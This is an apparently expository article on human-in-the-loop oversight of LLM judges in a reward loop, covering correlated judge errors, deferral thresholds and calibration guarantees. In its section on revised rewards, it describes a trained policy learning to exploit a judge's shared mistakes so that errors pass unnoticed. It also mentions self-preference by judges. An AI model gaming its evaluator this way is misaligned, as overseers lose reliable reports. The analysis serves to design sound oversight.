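These figures come from a hard test of two small, older models. Yagubyan chose responses of nearly equal quality, which the judges scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so some inconsistency is reasonable. Many comparisons in a reward loop will be easier, at least in the early rounds, but near-ties will become common once the loop is choosing among its best candidates.

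Judges do much better when they can check an output against a correct answer. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three human experts per item graded answers to 1,994 questions, using the correct answers as a reference. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80, and 27 of the models agreed with the experts about as well or slightly better. Four models agreed with the experts more closely than people typically agree with one another. Han and colleagues say these models may be more reliable, or may oversimplify difficult judgements.

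High consistency therefore doesn't rule out error. If all the judges on a panel shared a habit, such as always picking the longer response, the panel would look more trustworthy than any of them actually is.

### What a second approval is worth

Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and that judges approve right labels 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time. After one approval, the probability that the label is right is

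$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = 87.5\%$$

If a second judge errs independently of the first and also approves, the probability rises to 95.5%. If the second judge merely repeats the first, its approval adds nothing and the probability stays at 87.5%. Most real pairs of judges will be somewhere in between. One simple way to represent this is a second judge that copies the first half the time and otherwise decides independently:

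| Verdicts | Second judge independent | Copies half the time | Always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Two approvals | 95.5% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| One approval, then one rejection | 50% | 50% | Cannot happen |

In this example, copying makes agreement weaker evidence but doesn't affect the value of disagreement. A judge that copies half the time can disagree only when it judges independently, so its disagreement counts as much as an independent judge's. A loop can therefore treat disagreement as a real warning even if its judges may have a lot in common.

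The error grows with each repeated approval. A loop that treats five approvals from the same judge as independent will calculate a probability of 99.8%. If the judge always gives the same verdict, the correct probability is still 87.5%.

### How much independence a panel has

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how close a real panel comes to copying. The panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They classified sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, the collection with 100 human labels per pair that Lail also used, and Kohli counted a verdict as correct if it matched the human majority. A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

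$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth about 2.6.

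| Task | Equivalent independent votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (how two sentences relate) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (the same task, other sentences) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

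Of these tasks, RewardBench is the most similar to the comparisons in a reward loop, and its panel had the fewest equivalent votes. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task, but a designer can identify that judge only by checking the judges' verdicts against known answers.

Dawid and Skene's method did little to improve the panel's accuracy. On MNLI it reached 70.7%, slightly below a plain majority vote, and its best result closed about a tenth of the gap to the independent prediction. The method has no correct answers to work from, so it scores each judge against the emerging consensus. If most of the judges share a mistake, it rates them as accurate and the dissenter as unreliable.

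Some of what Kohli counts as error may be legitimate disagreement. When people split 55 to 45 on a pair, every judge that sides with the 45 is counted as wrong, even though that choice is reasonable. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity explains only a small part of the problem.

The results also show how disagreement would work as a trigger for asking a human. On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. Where at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Sending every split verdict to a person would catch about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but that person would have to review 681 pairs. The judges were unanimous on the other 29 errors, so no trigger based on disagreement could find them.

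Unanimity is still evidence, but weaker than it appears. The panel's verdict has a 72% chance of being right when the size of the majority is unknown, and a 90.9% chance when all nine judges agree. Unanimity multiplies the odds of being right by about four, compared with three for a single approval in the earlier example.

### Why different brands share mistakes

Choosing judges from different companies did little to make the panel more independent. Judges from the same family made only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's value fell from 2.2 votes to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also lowered it to 1.9.

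Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. There are now newer models than Kohli's judges, but this trend gives little reason to expect a panel of them to be more independent.

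Kim and colleagues also used individual models as judges, with each model's own answers as the answer key. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, and in some cases the overrating was much larger for models from the same provider. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. In a reward loop, this underrating could become a problem late in training, once the policy is more accurate than its judge on part of the task.

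Models may also favour their own work, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). This bias can affect a loop in which one model both writes the rewards and judges the results. Adding a second judge from the same model family would probably increase agreement without making the verdict much more reliable.

### Keeping track of a shared bias

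A shared bias is a common tendency that makes several judges err in the same way. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, published in November, built a method that allows for one when deciding whether to trust a label. It keeps a joint belief, meaning a probability for every combination of two unknowns: whether the current label is right, and whether a shared bias is active. At each step it makes one of five decisions:

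- Accept the current label.
- Inspect it, by asking another judge whether it is right.
- Relabel, by getting a fresh label that replaces the current one if the two differ.
- Arbitrate, by sending the case to a more reliable and more expensive source whose answer is final.
- Leave the case unresolved and pay a penalty.

The probability that an inspecting judge approves the label is

$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pm w + ud)}}$$

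The sign of $w$ is positive if the label is right and negative if it is wrong, so a larger $w$ means a more discerning judge. $u$ is 1 if the bias is active and 0 if it isn't, and $d$ is how strongly the bias favours the current label. With $w = 1$ and $d = 2$, the approval rates are:

| | Bias inactive | Bias active |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 73% | 95% |
| Label is wrong | 27% | 73% |

A wrong label is approved exactly as often when the bias is active as a right label is when the bias is inactive, so no number of inspections can separate these two cases. Suppose the label starts with a 70% chance of being right and the bias has a 25% chance of being active, but in fact the label is wrong and the bias is active. As inspections accumulate, JABER's estimate of the probability that the label is right settles at 87.5%, while the estimate from a method that ignores the bias approaches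 100%.

A method can't determine whether an inspection would be informative if it stores only the separate probabilities that the label is right and that the bias is active. Suppose both probabilities are 50%. If the realistic possibilities are "right without bias" and "wrong with bias", both have an approval rate of 73%, so JABER gets a fresh label instead of inspecting. If they are "right with bias" and "wrong without bias", the approval rates are 95% and 27%, so an inspection is very informative.

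JABER chooses its next step by working through the possible sequences of later steps and answers, and taking the one with the lowest expected total cost. Yang and colleagues compared it with a version that keeps separate beliefs and with a version that plans only one step ahead:

| Test | Cost compared with separate beliefs | Cost compared with planning one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, an error costs as much as 80 inspections | 4.65% lower on average | 10.05% lower |
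| Synthetic, an error costs as much as 20 inspections | 0–4% lower | 3.40% lower |
| Real model verdicts on 40 claims | 2.67% lower | 16.99% lower |
| The same 40 claims, with smaller penalties for errors and unresolved cases | 19.33% higher | |

In the synthetic tests, the answers were generated by the same formula that JABER uses to interpret them, and JABER was given the correct settings. The gains therefore show how much its calculations help when its assumptions hold. With the lower penalty for errors, JABER often saved money by accepting more wrong labels than the version with separate beliefs did, which is the right choice only if the designer has set that penalty correctly.

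The real test used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The researchers gave 32 claims a correct starting label and eight a wrong one. They also gave the judges the same background account, which was sometimes misleading, so that the judges' errors would be correlated. JABER finished with no errors, but so did the versions with separate beliefs and one-step planning, so these three differed only in the resources they used. A sequence of steps fixed in advance did exactly as well as JABER. The version that ignored shared bias made one error.

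One claim concerned the publication date of *The Hobbit*, which the shared account gave as a day too late. An inspection and a new label both agreed with the account. JABER estimated a 76% chance that the new label was correct, which was too low to accept, so it sent the claim to arbitration. The new label was in fact wrong, and arbitration restored the correct one. The arbiter was another language model that looked up its own evidence and did not see the shared account. The experiment therefore shows the value of a separate source of evidence, but not how well the method works with people.

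### Judges that cannot tell right from wrong

Yang and colleagues also examined existing verdicts on LLMBar, a benchmark for judges. On its adversarial questions, later verdicts supported a correct first choice 68.8% of the time and an incorrect one 68.5% of the time. At those rates, if a label has a 70% chance of being correct, an approval raises that chance to only 70.1%. Buying more verdicts cost more than accepting the first one because the extra verdicts gave almost no information about whether it was correct.

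On LLMJudge, a collection of relevance ratings for search results, further verdicts did help to identify errors, supporting correct labels 17 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. But the judges' replacement labels were wrong more often than the original labels. Judges like these could help choose which cases go to a person, who would then supply the new label.

A loop doesn't need to consult the judges first when a reliable answer is cheap. On the health questions in HealthContradict, replacement labels were 92.5% accurate when the model also received a passage supporting the right answer. These labels cost about the same as an inspection, and JABER bought one immediately for every question. When the model received two conflicting passages instead, its accuracy estimated from a small calibration set was 72.7%, so JABER left every question unresolved. Its actual accuracy was 80%,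 and relabelling everything would have been cheaper at low prices. A loop that underestimates a person's accuracy can likewise fail to ask when it should.

### Acting on disagreement and checking agreement

A split between judges is a good reason to ask a person once the loop has ruled out noise. The loop can check for noise by repeating the verdicts and swapping the order of the two outputs, which takes only computing time. If the split disappears, the comparison was probably close, and the loop can treat it as a near-tie. If each judge keeps to its verdict, more calls to the same judges won't resolve the split, and the loop should ask a person, provided the answer could change which reward it trains on next. Where people are themselves divided, the loop needs someone to decide whose preference counts rather than another person's vote.

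Agreement among judges shouldn't stop the loop from asking a human when the judges have a common reason to be wrong. They may all be reading the same mistaken summary of a training run, or the winning outputs may all be longer than the losing ones. The judges may also come from the same family as the model that wrote the reward. The risk grows as the policy trains on the judges' verdicts and learns to exploit their shared mistakes. In any of these situations, unanimous approval shouldn't replace a human check if accepting a bad reward would have serious consequences.

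A second opinion is more useful when it is based on different evidence. In the racing experiment, the judge agreed with people more often when it had driving data as well as video, which suggests that another measurement can help more than a second model watching the same video. A person can also provide separate evidence by watching the robot, but may repeat the judges' mistake if they read only the judges' summary.

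The designer can measure how informative the judges' agreement is by comparing how often they approve right and wrong labels. Their approval is useful evidence if they approve 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones, but almost useless if those rates are 68.8% and 68.5%. Estimating the rate for wrong labels requires a sample that includes the ones the judges approved as well as the ones they rejected. A loop that asks people only when its judges disagree will never find the wrong labels that all of them approved, so it will overestimate how informative their agreement is.

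## Setting the threshold for handing a decision to a person

To use a measure of doubt as a trigger, the designer has to choose the level at which the loop asks a person. The designer can calculate that level from how accurate the machine and the person are, how much harm an error does, and how much time and effort asking takes.

### A rule for a single case

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. In the usual form of Chow's rule, each refusal carries a fixed penalty, and the system refuses when its best answer is too unlikely to be right. A loop that hands a case to a person must also allow for the person's mistakes.

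Let $p$ be the probability that the machine's verdict is right, $q$ the probability that the person's is, $L$ the cost of an error and $c$ the cost of asking. Going ahead costs $(1-p)L$ on average, and asking costs $(1-q)L + c$. The loop should therefore ask when

$$p < q - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose the person is right 90% of the time ($q = 0.9$), an error carries a loss of 20 ($L$), and a question carries a loss of 1 ($c$). The threshold is then 0.9 − 1/20 = 0.85. When the loop's confidence $p$ is 0.8, the expected loss is 4 if it goes ahead and 3 if it asks. This is the earlier value-of-information calculation in another form. The answer reduces the expected loss from errors by $L(q-p)$, and the loop asks if that reduction is more than $c$.

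| Situation | $q$ | $L$ | $c$ | Ask when $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 0.85 |
| The person is tired | 0.8 | 20 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The person is tired and takes twice as long | 0.8 | 20 | 2 | 0.70 |
| The error is ten times as grave | 0.9 | 200 | 1 | 0.895 |
| The error is minor | 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 0.70 |

Making the error ten times as grave moves the threshold by less than 0.05, and the threshold never exceeds 0.9, however grave the error. Above 0.9, the machine is more accurate than the person, so asking would add errors. The threshold rises one for one with the person's accuracy. A designer worried about a grave error will therefore often gain more by giving the person better evidence or more time than by asking more often.

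The loop doesn't need a precise probability for every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which refusing to answer carries a fifth of the penalty for an error. The loop should then answer whenever one of two options is more than 80% likely, whether the figure is 88% or 96%. The penalty for asking can also vary by case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). The loop should require less confidence to answer on its own when a person would have to watch a ten-minute video than when a glance would be enough.

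So far, both kinds of error have had the same loss. In a reward loop, accepting a bad reward may waste a long training run, while rejecting a good one only delays progress. Suppose that these errors have losses of 100 and 10, that asking has a loss of 1, and that the person is again right 90% of the time. If $p$ is now the probability that the new reward is better, the expected loss is $100(1-p)$ for accepting it, $10p$ for rejecting it and $11 - 9p$ for asking. The loop should reject the reward when $p$ is below 58%, accept it above 98% and ask in between. If both errors had a loss of 20, it would ask between 15% and 85%.

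### When the machine's probability is wrong

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. A loop could similarly set a separate threshold for each type of task, with a stricter one where its judge is known to be overconfident.

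Content moderation shows how much harm an unreliable probability can do. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models decide whether posts and short videos broke a policy, then fitted a regression to predict whether each verdict was right. Its inputs were the model's output probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had marked the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. They chose the threshold that minimised the weighted total of errors and human reviews on held-out data, counting each review as 0.64 of an error, and compared the result with thresholds on the model's raw probability.

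| Model and data | Cost of never asking | Raw probability: cost (cases escalated) | Fitted probability: cost (cases escalated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, text | $127 | $138 (339) | $38 (148) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, text | $127 | $74 (248) | $41 (162) |
| GPT-4o-mini, video | $42 | $39 (110) | $22 (80) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, video | $42 | $80 (163) | $45 (64) |

Across both datasets, the raw threshold did worse than never asking a person in five of 16 combinations of model and data. The fitted threshold did worse than never asking in two, both on the harder video data.

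The published savings are too large, however. The cost formula leaves out the cost of each error a reviewer catches and then subtracts that cost as well, so it counts the same saving twice. Without that subtraction, the fitted threshold for GPT-4o-mini on text costs about $120, only slightly less than the $127 for never asking, and the raw threshold costs more than $200. At these prices, reviews save money only if more than 64% of the escalated verdicts are wrong. The published accuracy scores imply that about 70% were wrong with the fitted threshold and about a third with the raw one. Fitting the probability clearly helped, but the experiment is weak evidence that asking saved much money.

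A threshold can also be used to find disputes instead of errors. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave one model five moderator roles and looked for posts on which the roles gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. They set their thresholds on 200 posts and tested them on 1,000 others. The method ranked a post that divided human annotators above one that didn't 72% of the time, compared with 66% when using only the split in verdicts.

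### Training the machine around the person

The rule so far treats the person's accuracy as a single number, but people are better at some cases than at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising a form without pigment. If the decision to defer depended only on the model's confidence, those cases would go to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

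Madras and colleagues call their solution learning to defer. It trains the machine and its deferral rule to minimise the errors of the whole system, including the person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the joint loss in a form that can include a price for asking:

$$E\left[\mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y]\,(1 - r(x)) + \left(\mathbb{1}[m \neq y] + c(x)\right) r(x)\right]$$

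Here $h(x)$ is the machine's answer to case $x$, $m$ is the person's answer and $y$ is the correct one. The deferral rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true. The penalty $c(x)$ is a fraction of the penalty for an error. Madras and colleagues prove that the problem reduces to Chow's if the person's expected loss is the same in every case.

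Joint training matters most when the automated judge can't be good at everything. Suppose half of a loop's comparisons concern a robot's speed and half its style. A small judge could learn to be right 80% of the time on both, or 95% on speed and 55% on style. Training it alone would favour the first option, which averages 80% against 75%. But suppose a person is right 95% of the time on style and 60% on speed. If the person takes the style cases, the system is right 87.5% of the time with the first judge and 95% with the second. The judge should therefore specialise in what the person does badly, even though it scores worse when tested alone.

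Mozannar and Sontag describe a similar failure in a common two-step method, which trains a classifier first and then compares its confidence with an estimate of the person's accuracy. In their example, the classifier can only divide the data with a straight line. When it is trained alone, its line is a compromise between two groups and separates neither well. Joint training can fit the line to one group and leave the other to an expert who classifies it perfectly.

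The joint loss counts errors, and a count jumps from 0 to 1 with no slope for ordinary training to follow. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible label. The machine divides a total of 1 among the labels and "defer", and its loss on each example is

$$-\log s_y(x) - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\log s_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

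where $s_y$ is the share for the correct label and $s_{\text{defer}}$ the share for deferring. The first part rewards a correct answer. The second rewards deferring, but only on examples where the person was right.

Suppose A has a 70% chance of being the better output and the person is right 80% of the time. The average loss is then lowest when the shares are 39% for A, 17% for B and 44% for "defer", so the machine defers. If the person is right only 60% of the time, A has 44% and "defer" has 38%, so the machine answers A. Both results match the simple rule for when asking is free. A more general version of the loss handles other costs.

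Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss is consistent, meaning the functions that minimise it also make the best possible decision in every case. The proof allows functions of any shape and uses the true average loss, so it doesn't guarantee good results from a small model or a few hundred examples. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) considers a stronger property for restricted models, which is that minimising the surrogate loss should find a model that makes the system error-free if the permitted family contains one.

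Learning to defer requires examples with both the person's answer and the correct one. In a reward loop, the designer's verdict on a question of taste is the correct answer, so the loop has no designer errors to learn from and the rule reduces to Chow's, with a fixed cost for deferring. The method is more useful when hired annotators stand in for the designer. If the annotators and the designer label the same sample of comparisons, the loop can learn which kinds the annotators misjudge. Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers, so their results don't show how stable a real person's strengths and weaknesses are.

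### When people can take only so many cases

The simple rule does not limit how many cases go to a person. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an earlier method that minimises cost while keeping the share of refused cases below a set level, and proposes a version with two such limits.

The loop ranks a batch of cases by how far the person's expected accuracy exceeds the machine's, and sends the person as many from the top as they can handle. Suppose a threshold of 0.85 selects 200 of 1,000 comparisons, but the person has time for only 50. If the gap in accuracy at the 50th comparison is 0.2, the loop should use a threshold of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70. This is equivalent to raising the cost of a question from 1 to 20 × 0.2 = 4. Capacity for one more question would therefore save about 4 and cost only 1.

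A limit on how many cases go to a person needs a default for the cases beyond it. Keeping the current reward is usually safer than accepting a new one without review. The limit should also account for fatigue, because each extra case may lower the person's accuracy on all the others. With several experts, the loop must also divide the work among them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that controls the distribution of work and handles examples that some experts never labelled.

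### Thresholds with a guarantee

A designer who can't put a price on errors may still be able to name an acceptable error rate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose a confidence threshold so that the verdicts a judge is allowed to make agree with people at a chosen rate. The calibration works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of comparisons, 500 in the main experiments, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
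2. Starting from a very high threshold, the program counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons above it.
3. It calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, to allow for a lucky sample.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one before the bound exceeds the permitted rate.

The result is a threshold $\lambda$ for which

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

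with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of sample. Here $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of disagreement and $\delta$ the permitted chance that the calibration fails.

Suppose the judge's tolerated error rate is 10%, and so is the allowed chance of passing a threshold that exceeds that rate. A threshold that accepts the judge's verdict on 100 of the labelled comparisons then passes if five of those verdicts are wrong and fails if six are. A threshold that accepts fewer than 22 verdicts can't pass even if they are all correct, because a judge that is wrong 10% of the time would still get 21 in a row right more than 10% of the time.

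Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, in order of increasing cost. When one model's confidence in a comparison was too low, the comparison went to the next model, and if GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data and counted how often agreement with people reached the target.

| Data and target | Method | Comparisons decided by judges | Runs that met the target |
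|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement | GPT-4, threshold on raw confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| | GPT-4, calibrated with no allowance for luck | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| | *Trust or Escalate* | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | GPT-4, threshold on raw confidence | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| | GPT-4, calibrated with no allowance for luck | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| | *Trust or Escalate* | 63.2% | 91.0% |

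On the chatbot data, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every case. An 85% threshold on its raw confidence filtered out few errors, and calibration that didn't account for chance met the target about half the time.

Meeting the guarantee takes a lot of people's time. If a loop sent every undecided comparison to a person, 1,000 chatbot comparisons would produce 368 questions, or about 31 hours of work at five minutes each. Once the designer sets the agreement rate, the judge and the data determine the number of questions. If there are more questions than the person can answer, the designer has to accept a lower rate, find a better judge or leave some cases undecided.

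The guarantee also applies only to average accuracy across all accepted verdicts. A judge that is right on 97% of 80 easy comparisons and 62% of 20 hard ones is right 90% of the time overall, so it could meet a 90% target while deciding every case. The simple rule with a threshold of 0.85 would send the 20 hard comparisons to a person. A designer who knows the costs can apply that rule first, then use the guarantee to check the remaining verdicts.

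### A weaker guarantee that accepts more verdicts

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a less demanding test. It scores uncertainty by asking the judge about each pair in both orders. On the calibration sample, each accepted error adds $1 - \alpha$ to a running total and each accepted correct verdict subtracts $\alpha$. The program chooses the most permissive threshold for which the total is −1 or lower.

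With a permitted error rate of 10%, SCOPE's test allows nine errors among 100 accepted verdicts, while the test in *Trust or Escalate* allows five. SCOPE allows more because it keeps the error rate below 10% only on average over many possible calibration samples, so an individual sample can produce a threshold with a higher rate. *Trust or Escalate* limits the chance of that happening, which is more useful for a loop that calibrates once and then trains for a week.

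On average, SCOPE met its target on all five benchmarks, but the share of verdicts it accepted varied widely. With the permitted error rate at 10%, it accepted Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts on 93.5% of the pairs in RewardBench and 54.3% of those in MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. On JudgeBench, which has difficult questions in areas like reasoning and coding, it accepted 2.3% of verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B and 11.4% from Qwen2.5-14B. Both Qwen models are small, older judges that chose the better answer only about 60% of the time. With judges this inaccurate, the guarantee holds because the system leaves nearly all the pairs to people.

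### Choosing among several candidates

Eureka and similar loops choose the best of many candidates, and the pairwise guarantee doesn't extend easily to that choice. Lowering the threshold step by step works only if higher confidence means fewer errors. With more candidates, the judge spreads its probability over more options, and the link between confidence and accuracy weakens. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the higher of two thresholds gave lower agreement with people. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs of thresholds with five candidates and 34% with 20.

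The method first makes a shortlist. On labelled examples, it records where the judge ranked the candidate people preferred, and it makes the shortlist long enough to include that candidate about 90% of the time. If the preferred candidate was among the judge's top three in 90 of 99 examples, the shortlist has three places. The second stage picks a winner from the shortlist only if one candidate leads the others by more than a calibrated threshold. If each stage is right 90% of the time, the guarantee for the final choice is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

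With ten candidates and an 81% target, the two-stage method met the target in more than 90% of random splits of the data, for every judge and dataset in the main comparison. One-stage versions did so in 48–79%. With the largest judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the best two-stage version also decided more cases (64–72%, compared with 50–58%).

The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist doesn't miss the preferred candidate more often when the judge is confident. Li and colleagues found support for this in their data, but a policy that has learned to mislead the judge could violate it. The shortlist may be useful even when the second stage doesn't pick a candidate, because a person can compare three trained agents much faster than ten.

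### When a revised reward changes the cases

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the future cases are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that if someone shuffled them together, nobody could tell which were which. A reward loop breaks this assumption by design, because each revision of the reward changes the policy's outputs.

The change is also systematic, since a policy trained on the judge's verdicts learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong at calibration. If the policy later finds a trick that fools the judge every time, and a tenth of the accepted verdicts involve it, the error rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. The judge's confidence stays high, so the loop doesn't refer more decisions to a person and may even refer fewer, which would look like progress.

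The best evidence on what happens when the cases change comes from Jung and colleagues, who calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another. With an 85% target, 91.0% of the runs still met it, but the judges decided only 55.4% of the comparisons, compared with 63.2% without the change. With a 90% target, they decided 31.8%. This is encouraging for a loop whose new policy differs from the old one about as much as one chatbot differs from another. It is much weaker evidence about a policy that has trained against the judge, since none of those chatbots had. Badshah and colleagues say that strategic behaviour by models could weaken their guarantee, but they tested only fixed collections of answers, as did Li and colleagues.

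The most direct remedy is to recalibrate after each revision, but at five minutes per comparison, 500 labels take nearly 42 hours. Checking whether the old threshold still works takes less labeling, because it needs only a random sample of the verdicts that the threshold accepts. The answers the loop already collects can't replace this sample, since they come from cases below the threshold.

A sample of 100 accepted verdicts takes about eight hours to label, and a check that allows up to five errors will raise a false alarm 38% of the time if the true error rate is still 5%. Repeated checks also give bad thresholds more chances to pass by luck. If each of ten independent rounds has a 10% chance of approving a bad threshold, the chance of approving at least one is 65%. Limiting the chance to 1% per round keeps the total below 10%, but the sample of 100 can then contain at most three errors.

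Corrections that take less work give weaker assurance. In an experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor, about a hundred labels were enough to improve a judge's probabilities on a fixed set of coding answers, but better probabilities don't guarantee an error rate. Statisticians can also give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but this fails if the new policy does something that no calibration case contains. A method by Gibbs and Candès (2021), cited by Li and colleagues, adjusts the threshold as results come in, but in a reward loop it would require human labels on some of the accepted cases. Researchers have also begun to study deferral when the available experts change over time, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

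Each revision to the reward requires a new check of the threshold, so a designer can reduce the number of checks by making fewer, larger revisions. However, each larger revision may move the policy further from the calibration cases. If a check fails, the loop should stop using the old threshold and send a larger share of cases to people until it has enough labels to set a new one.

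## Spending a fixed budget of human judgements

A threshold determines when the loop asks a human but doesn't fix how many questions it asks. Many designers instead have a fixed budget, such as a contract for 5,000 comparisons or 40 hours of an engineer's time, and the loop has to choose which cases to send for judgement and when. Random selection is the baseline to beat because it takes almost no computation. Some published methods do many times better than random selection and others do worse, partly because they differ in how they handle the cases that no person labels.

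### Paying people to correct a model's labels

One way to stretch a budget is to let a model label everything and have people correct it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on two collections of comparisons: HH-RLHF, with 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and TL;DR, with 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Their method works in rounds:

1. Label. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and the user's criteria, and picks a winner in every pair.
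2. Train. A reward model learns from those labels.
3. Rank. For each pair, the program subtracts the labelled loser's score from the labelled winner's and sorts the pairs by this gap.
4. Divide. The program finds two bends in the sorted curve. Labels before the first bend are probably right, and those after the second are doubtful. If a gap is as far below zero as the first bend is above it, the program reverses the label without asking anyone.
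5. Ask. People label a batch of the remaining doubtful pairs.
6. Retrain. A new reward model learns from the human answers, each repeated four times, and from the model's labels that lie safely above the doubtful region. The program then returns to step 3.

Suppose the first bend is at a gap of 1.5. If the labelled winner scores 2.4 and the loser 0.3, the gap is 2.1 and the program keeps the label. If the winner scores 0.4 and the loser 0.6, the gap is −0.2 and the pair is a candidate for human judgement. At a gap of −1.8, the program reverses the label.

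The ranking can find scattered labelling mistakes because most of GPT-4o's labels are right and the mistakes conflict with their pattern. A consistent mistake, such as always preferring the longer reply, would give the affected pairs large gaps, so the ranking would not send them to a person. As a safeguard, the method also shows the user a few pairs with large gaps, less than 0.1% of the data. This can reveal that GPT-4o has misinterpreted the task, but probably not a bias that makes a few per cent of the labels wrong.

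On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with labels for 7%. Six per cent of HH-RLHF is about 9,700 comparisons, which would take about 800 hours at five minutes each. The human labels were all in the random quarter of the data that the method ran on, where people labelled about 24% of the pairs, close to the share GPT-4o gets wrong. The final reward model then labelled the whole collection.

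Per human label, the method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy as random choice on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Better choice of cases doesn't explain all of this. The random baseline, which the paper itself calls a strawman, simply adds human labels to GPT-4o's, without the repetition and filtering in step 6. A separate experiment, which started from the labels of the smaller GPT-4o mini, shows how much those two steps matter:

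| Version | HH-RLHF accuracy after five rounds | TL;DR accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, before any rounds | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repetition or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Retraining without human labels gained almost nothing. Adding well-chosen human labels gained hardly more when the program mixed them with tens of thousands of unfiltered model labels, which presumably outweighed them. A fairer test of the selection rule would give randomly chosen human labels the same repetition and filtering as the selected ones.

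### A yardstick made by a reward model

In these experiments, the program looked up each "human" answer in an existing dataset instead of asking a person. The researchers had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that conflicted with its scores, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They also used the altered labels as the standard for measuring accuracy.

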